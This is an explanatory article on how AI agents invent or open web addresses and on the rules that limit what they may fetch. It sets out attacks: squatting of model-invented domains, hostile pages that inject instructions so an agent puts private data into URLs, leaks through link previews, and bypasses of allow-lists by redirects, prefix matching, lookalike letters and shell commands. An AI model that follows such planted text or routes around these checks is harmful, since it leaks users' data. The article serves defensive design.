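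These rates don't reflect everyday use, because a program wrote the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard for a postal marketplace's campaigns. The researchers also counted only answers that contained an address. They ran every prompt at three levels of randomness, and the failure rate was 43 per cent at the highest level, compared with 33 and 35 per cent at the other two.

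"Non-existent domains" is also a misleading label, because most of the failed addresses were on real domains.

| What the model got wrong | Illustration | Share of the 809,455 URLs |
|---|---|---|
| The page, on a real site | `example.com/billing-help` | 49.7% |
| The subdomain, under a real domain | `billing.example.com` | 39.5% |
| The domain itself | `example-billing.com` | 10.8% |

An outsider can register only a domain that the model got wrong. Unit 42 counts about 87,630 URLs with such domains, or 4 per cent of all the URLs the models produced. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 250,000 unregistered domains, since 87,630 URLs cannot contain more than 87,630 domains. The larger figure may count hosts, but Unit 42 does not explain the difference.

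An earlier test used ordinary questions. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the internet security company Netcraft asked a model where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The model was GPT-4.1, according to ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025). It named 131 hosts, and the brands did not control 34 per cent of them. Nearly 30 per cent of all the hosts were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 per cent belonged to unrelated businesses. The test was small and the model is now old, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it showed that a model could answer a plain question with a login address that was open to takeover.

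Web search reduces the number of addresses that models invent, but does not eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that ten search-equipped models and research agents gave as citations. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the links failed to load and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the models had probably invented them. The figures are approximate because the archive misses some real pages. They also cover full addresses, not just domains, so many of the failed links may be to nonexistent pages on real sites, whose domains an attacker cannot register.

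Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works. The share of links that failed to load fell from 4.9–16.0 per cent to under 1 per cent. A smaller model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had rejected. Like an existence check for packages, a link test helps correct accidental errors but misses squatting, because a page on a squatted domain loads normally.

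### Invented domains that attackers later registered

Unit 42 also monitored new registrations of domains on its list and described six malicious or suspicious cases. On 8 March 2026, its test models invented a domain resembling a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, an attacker registered the domain and put up a fake shop that stole payment details. In another case, the gap between invention and registration was 51 days, and the site offered a malicious Android app.

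Unit 42 presents these cases as evidence that attackers are exploiting names that models invent, but they could also be coincidences. Attackers have long added words like "login" to brand names, a technique called combosquatting, and models build names in much the same way. An attacker registered one of the six domains, an imitation of a United Arab Emirates bank's, 11 months before Unit 42's test models produced it. In the postal marketplace case, files on the server showed that the attacker built the site with an AI coding assistant, but not that a model suggested the domain.

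The watch list has so many domains that a few malicious registrations would be likely anyway, and Unit 42 does not report how many of the listed domains outsiders registered in total. The sites targeted people rather than agents, and the study does not show that a model sent anyone to them. The watch list could still be useful to defenders, since it gave them 23 days' notice of the fake marketplace's domain.

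### How an address can carry private data out

When a program opens a URL, the website receives the whole address and commonly logs it, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. In a harmless example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, a user in London asks where to find cars for sale, and ChatGPT offers `https://example.com/car_search/London`. Opening the link reveals to the car site where the user lives.

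An attacker can do the same thing deliberately by planting text on a web page to persuade an agent to put private information into an address and open it. The page at that address doesn't have to exist, because the request itself carries the data. The user may notice nothing, since the agent can make the request in the background. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran such an attack 480 times against an agent based on a small Qwen model. The agent sent out private information in about 89 per cent of runs, even when its visible reply looked harmless. Larger models may resist better, but the experiment shows that reading an agent's replies is a poor way to detect a leak.

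An agent restricted to trusted domains can still leak data. A trusted site may redirect the request to an attacker's site. On a site that hosts users' content, the attacker may control the page that receives the data. Docker warns that agents could use broad domains such as `github.com` to send data out. Even an honest site operator receives information that the user never chose to share, and Anthropic notes that publishers may keep anything passed to them in a URL.

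A link can leak data even if the agent never opens it. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can load a preview of any link in a message. If an attacker gets an agent to write a link containing private data, loading the preview sends that data to the linked site without anybody clicking. The security company PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when people used it through Telegram. Rules on what the agent may open would not prevent this, so an organisation has to turn off previews or check the links in the agent's messages.

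### Four rules for what an agent may open

An agent program can restrict addresses in four main ways. It can allow only domains on a fixed list, accept only addresses that came from the user or an earlier result, accept only addresses that an independent index has already recorded, or check a domain's reputation and age. The table applies each rule to five requests.

| Address the agent tries to open | Fixed list | User or earlier result | Public index | Reputation and age |
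|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented domain that nobody has registered | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks or warns | Nothing to open |
| The same domain after an attacker registers it | Blocks | Blocks until a search returns it | Blocks or warns until the index records it | Age check warns, reputation check usually allows |
| A genuine page that the model remembers correctly | Blocks unless listed | Blocks until a search returns it | Allows | Allows |
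| A page published this morning on an old site | Blocks unless listed | Allows if the user supplies it | Blocks or warns | Allows |
| A page on a listed site, with private data added to the address | Allows | Blocks | Blocks or warns | Allows |

### A fixed list of domains

A fixed list suits an agent with a narrow job. A coding agent may need only the documentation sites for ten libraries, so the list blocks any invented domain, whether or not anybody has registered it. As with packages, a fixed list works badly for research. OpenAI argues that overly strict lists cause so many warnings that people learn to click through without thinking.

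What an entry allows depends on how much of the address the software compares. Suppose an administrator reads and approves the page at `https://docs.example.com/guide/install`. If the software compares the full address, the entry allows only that page. If it compares the host, the entry also allows the rest of `docs.example.com`, including a page that forwards visitors elsewhere. If it compares the registrable domain, `example.com`, the entry also allows `files.example.com`, where the company that owns the domain lets its users upload files.

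| Requested address | Full address | Host | Registrable domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com/guide/install` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `https://docs.example.com/guide/upgrade` | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| `https://files.example.com/user8841/install` | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| `https://docs.example.com/go?to=example.net` | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| `https://docs.example.com.example.net/guide/install` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

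Matching the full address is the safest option, but it stops the agent from opening the next page of a guide. Matching the registrable domain can let in files that anyone could have uploaded. Matching the host is a reasonable compromise only if the site keeps users' files on a separate host. On `github.com`, all users' files share a host, and only the path shows whose they are.

The fourth address, on the documentation site, redirects the agent program to `example.net`, which is not on the list. If the program checks only the original address, it opens `example.net` anyway, so it should apply the rule again at every redirect. Full-address matching also requires this check, because the owner of an approved page can later turn it into a redirect.

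The last address begins with the approved host but belongs to whoever owns `example.net`, since ownership depends on the end of a host name. According to Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 checked only whether an address started with a trusted name, so an attacker could have used a host such as `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com`.

Products also interpret the same entry differently. In Anthropic's web tools, `example.com` also covers subdomains such as `docs.example.com`, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*. In Docker's sandbox for agents, `example.com` covers no subdomains, and `*.example.com` does not cover `example.com` itself, according to Docker's *Policies*. An administrator who copies a list from Docker to Anthropic's tools may therefore allow subdomains unintentionally.

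Anthropic's search tool accepts entries with paths, such as `example.com/blog`, but its fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. If a developer lists `github.com/acme` to allow one company's repositories, the fetch tool can't open them, while listing `github.com` allows everyone's repositories.

Lookalike letters can also disguise a domain. Anthropic gives the example of `amazon.com` written with a Cyrillic "а", which looks identical but is a different domain. An allow-list blocks the lookalike unless an administrator pastes it in by mistake. A deny-list is easier to get past, because a lookalike of a blocked domain does not match the entry.

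### Addresses from the user or an earlier result

An agent program can check where an address came from instead of judging the site. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that can open a URL only if it has already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, one of the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch. According to Anthropic, the tool rejects an address that Claude writes from memory, and newer versions return the error `url_not_in_prior_context`.

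Limiting the tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation stops invented addresses without anybody having to maintain a list. It also stops the simplest kind of leak, because an address that contains the user's private data will not normally have appeared before. However, the tool also refuses correct addresses that haven't appeared. Even if Claude remembers exactly where a Python manual page is, it has to search for the page or ask the user for the link.

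This rule would probably add more searches for some models than for others. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 1,000 user prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 of them and GPT-5.3-chat for 140. A model that already searches for most prompts would need few extra searches.

The rule depends on whether an address has appeared, regardless of who put it there. If an agent reads the user's email through one of the developer's tools, a link in a stranger's message counts as an earlier result. When Anthropic launched the tool, Willison (2025) had hoped for a stricter version that accepted only URLs from the user's prompts. That version would close the gap, but it would also stop the agent from opening pages that its own searches found.

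In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that the rule was weaker in Claude's chat product than it looked. Willison (2026) reports that a hostile page could use its own links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. In response, Anthropic stopped the chat tool from following links in fetched pages. This makes some legitimate work harder, because an agent can no longer go from a manual's contents page to a chapter unless a search also returns the chapter. The change may not cover developers who use the tool through Anthropic's API. In August, Anthropic still listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source there, and it continues to warn against using the tool with untrusted input and sensitive data together.

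### Addresses already in a public index

OpenAI instead checks whether its web crawler has already recorded the exact URL that an agent is about to load automatically. The crawler explores the public web as a search engine does and has no access to anyone's conversations, so a URL it has recorded is unlikely to contain the user's private data. If the crawler hasn't recorded the URL, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

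OpenAI applies the check to ordinary chats, to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. The check also treats an address as safe for a chat if the user types it there, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an article by a security researcher.

Unlike Anthropic's rule, this one lets a model open a correct address from memory. It should also catch most invented addresses, because a crawler is unlikely to have recorded a page that never existed. But OpenAI designed the check to prevent leaks, and passing it does not show that a page is trustworthy. An attacker can register an invented domain, publish a page there and wait for the crawler to find it.

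The check produces false alarms for pages too new for the index, pages behind a login, and addresses a site creates for a single visitor. OpenAI explains that some sites ask not to be indexed, and that ChatGPT then asks users for confirmation before opening any of those sites' links. A company that opts out for privacy therefore makes its own site look suspicious to ChatGPT's users.

An agent can also still leak small amounts of information through its choice of which public pages to open. Embrace The Red still calls the check a significant improvement, but notes that it protects users only where OpenAI's developers have applied it. ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked earlier safeguards of this kind.

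### Reputation and age checks

The least restrictive approach is to allow every domain except those that look dangerous. Claude Code has used a check of this kind. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) reports that the program sends the host name to an Anthropic server, which replies whether the tool may fetch from that host, and infers that Anthropic keeps a list of malicious domains.

A reputation check blocks known malicious sites and rarely interrupts legitimate work. Like any deny-list, it is weakest against newly squatted names. Unit 42 observed that domains can start serving malicious content within hours of registration.

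An age check covers some of that gap. A warning for any domain less than 30 days old would have flagged the fake postal marketplace on its first day, but it would have missed most of the imitation bank campaign, which ran for nearly a year. Someone who buys an expiring domain before the registry deletes it may also keep the original registration date, so the domain still looks old. An age check also flags honest sites for new companies, products and events, which users often want an agent to look up.

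Asking the model whether an address looks safe is a poor substitute for either check. *MalURLBench* (2026) tested 12 models with 61,845 attacks that disguised malicious sites through the subdomains, paths and queries in their addresses. The models often accepted these addresses. *ClaimMirage* (2026) found that claims written into a domain name can change how a model judges the threat. An attacker chooses the domain name, so the model would be relying partly on the attacker's description of the site.

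### Requests that bypass the fetch tool

A rule built into a fetch tool covers only that tool. An agent that can also run shell commands can request a page with a program such as `curl`, which bypasses the check on where the address came from. Anthropic says that when Claude Code's sandbox is on, these requests go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the domain and asks the user about new ones. The proxy does not inspect the contents of requests, so a command could still send private data to an allowed domain. Anthropic also warns that some requests may get past the filter by appearing to go to an allowed domain while reaching a different one.

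An agent that handles private data needs the same restrictions on every route to the web. The simplest way is to switch off network access for shell commands and leave the fetch tool as the only route. If shell commands also need network access, a short list of allowed domains limits where they can send data, as long as strangers can't receive data through any of those domains.
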